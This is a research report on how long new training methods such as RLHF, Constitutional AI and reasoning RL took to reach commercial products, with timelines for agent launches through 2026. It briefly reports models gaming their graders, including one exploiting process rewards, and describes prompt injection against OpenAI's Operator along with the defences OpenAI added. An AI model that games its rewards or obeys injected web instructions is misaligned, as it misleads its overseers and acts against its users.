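# How long new AI training methods take to reach commercial use, and what this suggests for long-horizon agents

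## What is being timed: from a new training method to general use

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make whatever led to a good score more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now apply RL to tasks that take many steps and would occupy a skilled person for hours. They want to build agents, which are models that can run code, search documents, click through web pages, and keep working without a person watching. Such abilities usually exist inside a laboratory before anybody outside can buy them, and the question is how long that gap lasts.

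How long a new training method takes to reach commercial use depends on which events mark the start and the end. Suppose a company publishes a result in January, gives the model to its own engineers in February, gives a few customers access in April and opens it to all customers in July. The wait for general access is six months from publication, five from internal use or three from the first customer access, and most of the firms that could use the product may not do so for years. The answer also depends on whether one tracks the training method or a particular model, and on how long a task must be to count as long-horizon.

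### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason or act. For years, most progress came from pre-training, which OpenAI scaled up by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). But since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

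The relevant part of post-training here is reinforcement learning (RL), which takes several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. In reasoning RL, a model writes out a long chain of reasoning and is rewarded for reaching a correct answer in areas where answers can be checked, such as mathematics or programming. OpenAI's o1 began the wave of models trained this way. Long-horizon RL applies the same idea to tasks that take many steps over hours or longer.

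Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe the environments and tasks that this training needs. An environment determines what actions the model can take and what happens when it takes them. A task is an instruction plus a grader. In a typical programming case, the environment is a copy of a software project with a known bug, the task is to fix it, and the grader runs the project's tests. The model makes many attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm compares them so that it can favour what the successful attempts did. The comparison helps only if some attempts pass and others fail.

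### What changes when the task is long

*Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) models an attempt as a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, where the reward on a long task is zero at every step before the last. This creates two problems. The first is credit assignment. If an agent takes 300 steps and fails the final test because of a bad choice at step 12, all 300 steps get the same zero, including the sensible ones. The second is exploration, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, call a dilemma because a model needs successes to improve and a weak model seldom produces them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a task to be solvable at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts.

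The Oxford Martin essay estimates that RL on tasks that take a person an hour or two provides something like a millionth of the information per unit of computing that pre-training does. In pre-training, each token gives the model at most 16 bits to learn from, and about 3 bits once training is well under way and the model can guess most of what comes next. A task graded pass or fail gives at most one bit, however long the attempt. Attempts by early reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and the essay's guess for tasks of an hour or two is a million.

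These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay qualifies them. Graders can give partial credit, and much of what a model learns from internet text is worthless. RL has clearly worked despite these limits. But the information in a pass-or-fail result also affects timing, because it reaches a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the chance of success is p, the information is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is about 0.14 bits at a 2% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%. So learning is slow at the start, when nearly everything fails, and slow again at the end, when a developer is trying to make an agent that usually works reliable enough for customers. A laboratory can demonstrate an ability long before it reaches that second stage.

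Researchers are working on ways to give agents more frequent feedback during training. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) combines finer credit for individual steps with a curriculum. Zhao and colleagues branch attempts into trees and compare sibling branches with different outcomes to find which step made the difference. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and found that, across the field, a single score at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by creating step-by-step feedback.

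Each attempt also costs money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480. If the developer reuses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize supplies tasks, so it has an interest in arguing that developers should pay more for them, but the arithmetic is easy to check and shows how cost grows with the length of each attempt. Environments add to the cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a task, and one put a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Cheap replicas tend to be buggy. Graders also need many rounds of repair, because models find ways to score without doing the work (reward hacking).

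Most of these obstacles explain why long-horizon ability took so long to be demonstrated, but they explain much less about how quickly it reaches customers afterwards. Some, such as unreliability and running costs, also affect this later stage. An agent that needs a million tokens to finish a job, for example, is expensive to serve. The Oxford Martin essay also hypothesises that skills learned through RL spread less readily to neighbouring tasks than skills learned in pre-training. If that is right, a lab could achieve strong results on the tasks it trained for well before it has a generally useful product.

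### The chain of dates

Between laboratory and ordinary use there are five dates worth keeping apart.

- **First demonstration:** somebody shows that the method works, in a paper, a test result or an announcement.
- **Internal deployment:** the company's own staff put a model to work.
- **Limited release:** selected customers, testers or one subscription tier get access.
- **General availability:** any paying customer can use the product without a waiting list or special approval.
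- **Broad use:** a large share of the people or firms who could use it do use it.

The order can vary. A company may skip the limited release or give outside testers access before most of its staff, and a model may stop at any stage.

Researchers disagree about what internal deployment means. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the company (AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the infrastructure for this work). A model that is sold to the public and also writes its developer's training code therefore meets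 the second definition but not the first. Only the first definition covers an unreleased model that just drafts letters for the personnel department, although Charnock and colleagues think it very unlikely that a company would keep a model to itself and give it no privileged work.

Whether outsiders can also buy a model matters a great deal for measuring a delay, but hardly at all for oversight, which is what Charnock and colleagues care about. Under the exclusive definition, internal deployment has a fixed end, the day of external release, but under theirs it can continue for as long as the model is in service. They suggest the term "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use. A study of release delays has to measure how long a model stays unreleased in this sense.

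Even then, the boundaries of internal deployment are unclear. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites a looser definition from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that leaves room for a few outside experts, which comes close to a limited release. He also quotes Anthropic's account of giving staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training and gradually widening their use, so internal deployment began before the model was finished. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, similarly criticise a proposed US federal framework for treating deployment as a single event when in practice it is a gradual transition.

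Companies announce their products but don't generally announce when an experiment first worked, so outsiders usually have to date a new method from its first public demonstration. Any interval measured from publication is therefore a minimum.

### Following the method or following the model

In a hypothetical case, a company demonstrates a new form of RL in January with a model called Alder, which is expensive to run and never sold. In April the company shows test results for Birch, a cheaper successor trained the same way, and in May any paying customer can use Birch.

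The method interval is the time from the first demonstration of a training method to the first generally available product that uses it, regardless of the model. Here it is four months, from January to May. The model interval is the time from the first evidence that a particular model exists to that model's general availability. It is one month for Birch, and Alder has none because it never became generally available.

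Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The method interval is useful for estimating when customers will get the new ability, whether or not Alder itself is released. An estimate of when Alder will go on sale should use model intervals and must also account for models that were never released.

Alder is also what statisticians call a censored case, meaning that its end has not yet been observed and only a minimum duration is known. As of December, Alder has gone at least eleven months without general availability. Leaving it out of the count would make the company look faster than it is, while recording it as eleven months would wrongly treat December as the release date. If the company has scrapped Alder, it will never be released, which is different from a long wait.

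The method interval also has a weakness, because a product's ability to work on long tasks may come from something other than its training. Chen and colleagues separate the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the control loop, stores notes and retries failed steps. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The launch of an agent that can work for five hours therefore does not by itself show that a new kind of RL reached the market that day.

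### How long is long?

Dating the first long-horizon capability requires choosing a threshold, which can be set on more than one scale. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential steps it requires. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, uses time instead. It defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task can be long on one scale and short on the other. For example, filling in a tedious web form may take a hundred clicks but only ten minutes.

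On METR's scale, the choice of threshold moves the start date by a year or more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. A later version of the same paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met a half-hour threshold in early 2025, but of these three models only Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, meets a threshold of a full working day. A product that opened to all customers in March 2026 would therefore have taken more than a year under the half-hour threshold and about a month under the full-day one.

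The gap between the start dates depends on how fast time horizons grow. METR's paper found that they have doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates roughly tenfold growth a year from METR's updated figures and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The table shows what each rate implies if it stays constant.

| Threshold | Months after the half-hour mark, doubling every seven months | Months after the half-hour mark, tenfold a year |
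|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 21 | 11 |
| 16 hours | 35 | 18 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 44 | 23 |

The required success rate matters as much as the task length. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), coding agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The figure for a model released in the same month is 12 hours. The Report's evidence stops in December 2025, which explains some of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the difference between succeeding reliably and succeeding half the time. Requiring a higher success rate makes every start date later, so the wait for a product looks shorter.

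Using the date a model first crosses a threshold on METR's page as the starting point would be misleading. The page covers public models, so such a model has usually already been released. The measured delay between capability and release would therefore be close to zero, however long the company had the capability internally.

### Learning from past cases

Once a start and a finish are fixed, a forecaster can begin with a base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened in comparable situations. The cases the forecaster treats as comparable are the reference class, and choosing them takes judgement. RLHF and reasoning RL are the obvious candidates because both were new ways of training language models that recently went from research result to mass-market product. Neither involved rewards that arrive after hours of work, and a forecaster who thinks this difference slows the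 step from demonstration to product should expect long-horizon RL to take longer than RLHF or reasoning RL did.

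## Case histories of earlier training methods

RLHF took about four and a half years to go from its first well-known paper to a product any paying customer could use. Later methods seem to have taken months. Part of that difference is real, but much of it depends on which event one treats as the start.

### RLHF, 2017 to 2022

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't easily write a formula for it, such as a robot scrambling an egg. The work did not involve language. A person could in principle score the robot's behaviour directly, but RL needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score. So the team trained a second model to predict the person's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

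Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When two options have equal total scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, while the agent practises using the current scores. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks required at most five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

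Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human ratings from as early as 2011 and describe their own contribution as scaling that approach up to deep learning.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labellers chose the best of four pieces of text, and the team trained a reward model on these choices, then used RL to train GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. They also added a penalty for straying from the original model, which made the reward r − β log(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model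 can drift into incoherent text that scores highly.

The results were encouraging but far from a product. With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's style to the untrained model's 86% of the time. Summarising news articles and Reddit posts went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble, so Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers". Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the team suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a shortcut. On the Reddit posts and the style task, the researchers agreed with one another's choices only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers' choices 38% to 46% of the time (random guessing would give 25%). The better summaries also needed fresh labels throughout training, which complicated the process.

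These were problems with people and data more than with the algorithm. In September 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, returned to summarisation with larger models. They collected labels in batches and kept much closer contact with their labellers, and people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones.

OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, on its commercial interface for developers (API) in January 2021. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* describes this stage as a pilot with select customers. Labellers wrote and ranked answers to prompts from these customers, which provided training data. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. Axios also reported the change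 in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). It came 55 months after the first paper on the training method and 28 months after the method was first used on a language model.

The amount of computing needed does not explain the wait. OpenAI said the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power and data used for pre-training, and its labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. One remaining technical obstacle was that tuning a model on customers' tasks made it worse at some others, which the company called an alignment tax. OpenAI largely fixed this by mixing some of the original pre-training data into the RL phase.

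A bigger reason is that OpenAI did not offer customers any language model until it launched its API in June 2020, 36 months after the first RLHF paper. The tuned models then took seven months to reach selected customers and another twelve to become the default. A laboratory that invents a training method today already has paying customers and a system for serving models to them, so the 55-month figure includes a delay that shouldn't recur.

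The end date is also unclear, because the models that became the default in January 2022 were probably not RLHF models in the strict sense. OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that they used a "similar but slightly different training method". Hardly anybody noticed until late 2022, when *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, drew attention to it. Its author had spent months attributing the odd behaviour of one of these models, text-davinci-002, to RLHF. OpenAI then published a description of its models, which commenters on the post summarised. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations written by people and model outputs that labellers gave the top score. The next version, text-davinci-003, was trained using RL against a reward model. It came out at the end of November 2022, in the same week as ChatGPT.

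On the strict reading, RLHF took 65 months from the first paper and 38 from its first use on a language model. On the looser reading, it took 55 and 28. The looser reading is defensible because customers were already getting models shaped by the same human ratings, and some of the imitated outputs may have come from models trained with RLHF. But the ten-month difference depends entirely on a training detail in a footnote that customers had no reason to read, and there are probably other cases like this.

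ChatGPT, a free chat website, extended the use of RLHF-trained models from software developers to the general public. Its user numbers measure adoption, not how long RLHF took to reach commercial use.

### AI feedback: Constitutional AI to Claude

The next method changed one component of RLHF. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmfulness with a model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles.

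Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers a set of provocative requests, often badly. It then criticises each answer against a principle drawn at random from the list, rewrites the answer, and repeats the process, and the team trains a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, which uses RL, this model produces two answers to each request, and a model picks the better one as if answering a multiple-choice question. The team trains a preference model on these choices, and the preference model supplies the reward, as in RLHF. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of labels that RLHF typically uses, although people still labelled answers for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels alone.

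*Constitutional AI* came out on 15 December 2022. Anthropic launched its assistant Claude 89 days later, on 14 March 2023. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes Claude as "trained with Constitutional AI".

Both the start and end dates of that interval are uncertain. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic asks interested businesses to request access, so the March 2023 release was wider than before but still limited. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), dated 11 July 2023, uses the phrase "generally available", but only for the United States and the United Kingdom. Counting to that date gives an interval of seven months.

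The start date is a bigger problem. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot to Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*, which quotes a TechCrunch article, mentions a closed beta in late 2022, so some outsiders were using Claude at about the time the paper appeared, and possibly before. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before the launch, Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

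Claude's model interval, from spring 2022 to March 2023, was roughly ten months to a year. This can't simply replace the three-month figure, because Anthropic has not said whether the spring version used Constitutional AI. Anthropic's earlier assistants used ordinary RLHF, and the first Claude may have too. But the company did have a working assistant for most of a year before customers could request it. It used some of that time to prepare. A spokesperson quoted by Slashdot said that Anthropic had spent several months on the infrastructure for serving models. The rest of the delay was strategic, as was part of the time OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 in the winter of 2022–23.

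Constitutional AI may have moved quickly because most of the components already existed. The reward model, the RL algorithm and the starting model all came from RLHF, and Anthropic acknowledges that the work would not have been possible without it. Bai and colleagues also list shorter iteration time among their motives. Changing the objective in RLHF means collecting new labels from people, whereas in Constitutional AI a researcher edits a sentence and has a model relabel the data. The three or seven months therefore measure how long it took to modify an existing method. They are much more useful for judging long-horizon RL if one regards it as a modification of reasoning RL than if one regards it as a new method.

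### Why the publication date is a poor start

InstructGPT shows how publication dates can mislead. The paper describing it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), was submitted to arXiv on 4 March 2022, when the models had already been the default on OpenAI's API for 36 days. A dataset built from arXiv submission dates would therefore show the product coming out before the method. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had released the paper with the product on 27 January, which would make the interval zero, but neither figure measures how long the work took.

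If a developer publishes a method only when it has a product to sell, the time from publication to commercial use will always look short. In 2017 OpenAI was a research organisation with no product, and it published RLHF as soon as the method worked on Atari games. By 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It did publish safety techniques, including Constitutional AI. Long-horizon RL makes models more capable, so if companies treat it as Anthropic described, they will publish it late or not at all.

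The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A company that wants attention may show a result before it has a product, as OpenAI did with o3, which makes its wait look longer than that of a company that kept quiet.

### Reasoning RL, 2022 to 2025

For reasoning RL, the method interval is zero if counted strictly from first official demonstration to first product, because OpenAI announced o1 on the day it released the first version. There was no earlier paper to count from.

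The Chinese company DeepSeek later gave the clearest public account of how the method works in January 2025, when it described how it trained its R1 model. The model writes a group of answers to the same mathematics or programming problem. A simple program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek used no human ratings of the reasoning in its main experiment, and the model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from about 16% to 71%.

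OpenAI has said less about its work, and the history of o1 comes mainly from journalists. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* traces it to a group called MathGen, which was already teaching models to solve high-school math competition problems in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. After advances in 2023, OpenAI set up a team under the researcher Daniel Selsam to develop the approach, and according to TechCrunch, that team's work contributed to o1. The project had to compete within the company for skilled staff and a large number of processors.

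The public first heard of it in November 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on two unnamed people, who described a letter from staff researchers to OpenAI's board about a powerful discovery. Other reports gave the project's name as Q-star and said that it could do grade-school mathematics. These reports are weak evidence of when the method first worked, because the story may have exaggerated the result and the leak may have come well after it. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough*, a forum post responding to the story, notes that part of the account had already been disputed and that academics had been exploring similar ideas for a while.

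One of those academic ideas was very close. In March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a language model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the chains that reach the right answer. STaR doesn't give failed attempts negative scores, but it uses the same principle of rewarding a chain of reasoning for its final answer.

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024 (Metz, 2024). The first version, o1-preview, lacked familiar ChatGPT features such as web browsing and file uploads. Anyone who paid for ChatGPT Plus could use it that day, subject to a weekly message limit, which is enough to count as general availability. The release came ten months after the Reuters story, about two years after MathGen's early work and 30 months after STaR.

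OpenAI released a preview of o1 before the full version was finished, and commercial considerations may have influenced the date. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told GZERO Media (2024) that the reasoning function still felt very early, which was why the company called it a preview, and that the timing seemed to coincide with its attempt to raise money at a higher valuation. This is one observer's inference, but if it is right, a company can shorten the last stage by several weeks or months by lowering its standard for release. The full version of o1 followed on 5 December 2024, 84 days after the preview.

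Two weeks later OpenAI showed test results for o3, the next model in the series. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the demonstration. Customers got the underlying improvement sooner, in a smaller model called o3-mini, which came out on 31 January, 42 days after the demonstration. The wait for o3 was partly due to a change of plan. In February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would fold o3 into GPT-5 and not sell it separately, but he reversed that decision in April. ARC Prize, an organisation that had run one of the December tests, also reported that the o3 on sale was a different model from the one it had tested, so 117 days is only approximately the wait for one fixed model.

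Rivals followed quickly:

| Company | Model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

These intervals understate the time needed to build a reasoning model from nothing. DeepSeek published the RL algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and took about eleven months to go from that algorithm to a product. That is close to the ten months between the Q-star story and o1-preview, and the evidence for it is much better. Similarly, Claude opened to customers on request 104 days after ChatGPT was released, but Anthropic had already had a version of Claude for months. In both cases, the rivals were well advanced before the first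 product appeared, and its release probably affected their decision to ship more than their ability to do so.

One company's caution therefore has a limited effect on when customers get a new method. If OpenAI had not released o1 in September 2024, reasoning RL would most likely still have reached the public by early 2025. Agent products built on reasoning RL began to appear at about the same time.

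### Methods that never visibly arrived

RLHF, AI feedback and reasoning RL all reached products, and choosing only such cases creates survivorship bias. Leaving out methods that stalled makes the typical wait look shorter and more certain than it is.

Debate makes a good comparison with RLHF because the same people worked on both. In May 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training models by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge could follow the argument even when the question itself was too hard, since it should be easier to expose a lie than to defend one. All three also helped apply RLHF to GPT-2 the following year, and RLHF reached customers 28 months after that. As of October 2026, 101 months after debate was proposed, no developer has announced a generally available product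 trained with it.

Perhaps nobody tried very hard to bring debate into commercial use. Anthropic lists it among the safety techniques that can only work on large models, and says such techniques are often economically valuable but do not have to be.

Debate deserves less weight than the other cases because it was always a research programme for supervising future systems, whereas long-horizon RL has customers waiting for it. It still deserves some weight, because RLHF had no obvious commercial purpose in 2017 either.

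Process reward models are harder to classify. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023. People had labelled about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and a model trained on those labels could judge each step of a solution, not just the final answer. The team used it to choose the best of many finished solutions and solved 78% of a set of competition problems. Lightman also worked in the MathGen group, so the method may well have gone into o1, which would make the delay 16 months, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1 and dropped them, partly because its model learned to exploit them. If no product uses the method, the delay is 41 months so far.

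The median time for the three successes is ten months (55 for RLHF, three for AI feedback and ten for reasoning RL). Adding debate and process rewards raises the median to 16 months if o1 used process rewards, and to somewhere between 41 and 55 if no product has used them. A typical figure based on three successes is therefore fragile. The two added cases can't supply a failure rate, though, because they were chosen for their lack of a visible product.

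### Is the wait getting shorter?

The table counts from calendar month to calendar month.

| Method | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | First paper, June 2017 | InstructGPT as API default, January 2022 | 55 |
| RLHF | First use on a language model, September 2019 | InstructGPT as API default, January 2022 | 28 |
| RLHF, strict sense | First use on a language model, September 2019 | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, November 2022 | 38 |
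| AI feedback | Paper, December 2022 | Claude on request, March 2023 | 3 |
| AI feedback | Paper, December 2022 | Claude 2 open to all in the US and UK, July 2023 | 7 |
| Reasoning RL | STaR, March 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 30 |
| Reasoning RL | Press reports, November 2023 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 10 |
| Reasoning RL | OpenAI's announcement, September 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 0 |
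| Debate | Paper, May 2018 | None announced by October 2026 | More than 101 |
| Process rewards | Paper, May 2023 | None announced by October 2026 | 16 if part of o1, otherwise more than 41 |

The figures 55, 3 and 0 in this table mostly reflect changes in developers' publishing habits, so picking them out to show a dramatic acceleration would be misleading. The first is counted from an experiment on Atari games, the second from a paper published while customers were already testing the product, and the third from a product launch.

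Measured from its first public use on a language model, RLHF took 28 months to reach commercial use, AI feedback took three to seven, and reasoning RL took 30, so the acceleration disappears. The outlier, AI feedback, reused most of its predecessor's machinery. The comparison is weak for reasoning RL because STaR came from outside OpenAI and nobody knows how much it influenced o1. But counting from MathGen's 2022 work gives a similar figure of about two years.

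The evidence for a real shortening is stronger in the later part of the process. RLHF took 16 months to go from GPT-2 to a pilot with selected customers and another 12 to become the default. Reasoning RL went from a reported internal result to every paying ChatGPT subscriber in 10 months, and DeepSeek went from a published algorithm to a free product in 11. A plausible cause is that by 2024 the companies had customers, serving infrastructure and competitors close behind them. However, the 10 months is a minimum, because the result must have existed before anyone leaked it, and a few more months of secrecy would remove much of the gap.

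## Case histories of long-horizon agent products, 2024 to 2026

The last stage, from first outside user to ordinary customer, is easiest to time in agent products because developers announce the date each time they widen access. Anthropic and OpenAI launched the ten products below between October 2024 and September 2026. Half reached ordinary paying customers in about a week or less, and the slowest took about six months.

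In the table, a product counts as open once subscribers on the basic paid plan (about $20 a month) or all developers on the company's API could use it. A release only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, at $200 a month, counts as limited.

| Product | First outside access | Open to ordinary paying customers | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024, all API developers | Same day | 0 |
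| Operator | 23 January 2025, Pro subscribers in the US | Late July 2025, as part of ChatGPT agent | About 180 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025, Pro | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Claude Code | 24 February 2025, limited research preview | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Codex | 16 May 2025, Pro, Team and Enterprise | 3 June 2025 | 18 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025, Pro | Late July 2025 | About 7 |
| Claude Cowork | 12 January 2026, Max subscribers | Within the week | Under 7 |
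| ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026, all plans on desktop | Same day on desktop, days later on web and mobile | 0 to a few |
| Agents API | 10 September 2026, all API developers | Same day | 0 |
| Dots | 29 September 2026, Pro and Business Premium | December 2026 | 63 to 93 |

The measured waits change if we use the companies' own release labels. OpenAI called Codex a research preview until 6 October 2025, which makes the wait 143 days instead of 18. Anthropic still labelled computer use a beta more than a year after launch. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announces access for every developer but describes general availability as still to come. These labels matter to firms that won't build on unfinished software, but counting only "general availability" announcements would mean recording long waits, or waits that haven't ended, for products that customers were already paying to use.

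### Two agents launched ten days apart

OpenAI trained both Operator and deep research with RL and launched them ten days apart for Pro subscribers. Ordinary subscribers got deep research 23 days after its launch but waited about six months for Operator's capabilities.

Operator used a web browser on the customer's behalf, for example to order groceries or fill in forms. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the underlying model received a screenshot, reasoned in writing about what to do next, then clicked, scrolled or typed, and repeated this until it had finished or needed the user. OpenAI said it had trained the model with RL on simulated and real browser tasks, but *Computer Use Gains Momentum* noted that the company did not disclose the architecture or training methods in detail.

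Deep research searched the web, read what it found and wrote a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained it with end-to-end RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using the same methods as for o1. "End-to-end" means the reward depends on the result of the whole job and the model works out its own steps. The alternative is for engineers to connect several models with fixed rules. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the team argued that optimising directly for the outcome gives much better results than connecting models this way.

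This makes deep research the clearest example of extending reasoning RL to longer jobs. Every ChatGPT Plus subscriber had access to it 166 days after the release of o1-preview. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) identifies the underlying model as an early version of o3, so Pro subscribers were using a form of o3 44 days after OpenAI demonstrated it and about ten weeks before it went on sale.

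The 23-day wait was largely due to cost. OpenAI called deep research very compute-intensive and at first limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month. It also wanted time for more testing and infrastructure work, and predicted that Plus subscribers would get access in about a month. Free users got access on day 81, with a limit of five queries a month, when a cheaper version built on the smaller o4-mini model was ready.

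OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it would widen access once it was confident in the agent's "safety and usability at scale", but usability was poor. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the model succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people. In OpenAI's own trials, it added a shopping list to a to-do app in all ten attempts but found a suitable house on a property site in only three out of ten. Results also depended on how the request was phrased, and few customers know in advance which phrasing an agent needs. Operator found a London concert hall in eight out of ten attempts when the request gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, but in only three out of ten when it didn't.

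Safety was harder too, because Operator could buy the wrong item or send an email by mistake. A web page could also contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The model detected all but one of these attacks in an early internal test. OpenAI added a list of blocked sites, a second model to detect suspicious content, and a requirement that the user confirm purchases and other significant actions.

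OpenAI took far longer to offer ordinary subscribers Operator's ability to act on websites than deep research's ability to read them, although it had trained both agents with RL. The risk of letting software act may explain some of the difference, but Operator was also less reliable. When OpenAI brought these abilities to ordinary subscribers, it used a new model that combined Operator's browsing with deep research, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent Can Create Your Spreadsheets and Presentations*. This suggests that the old model was part of the problem. At the time, BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* speculated that the computing needed for virtual browsers might be another reason for the delay.

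Anthropic had released a similar but weaker agent to all developers on its API three months before Operator. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, or 22.0% with more steps allowed, and warned that the feature was error-prone. Several companies were already trying it on tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks, a restriction that is easier to ask of developers than of consumers. How good an agent must be before release evidently depends on who will use it, so a quick developer beta is weak evidence that a consumer product will follow soon.

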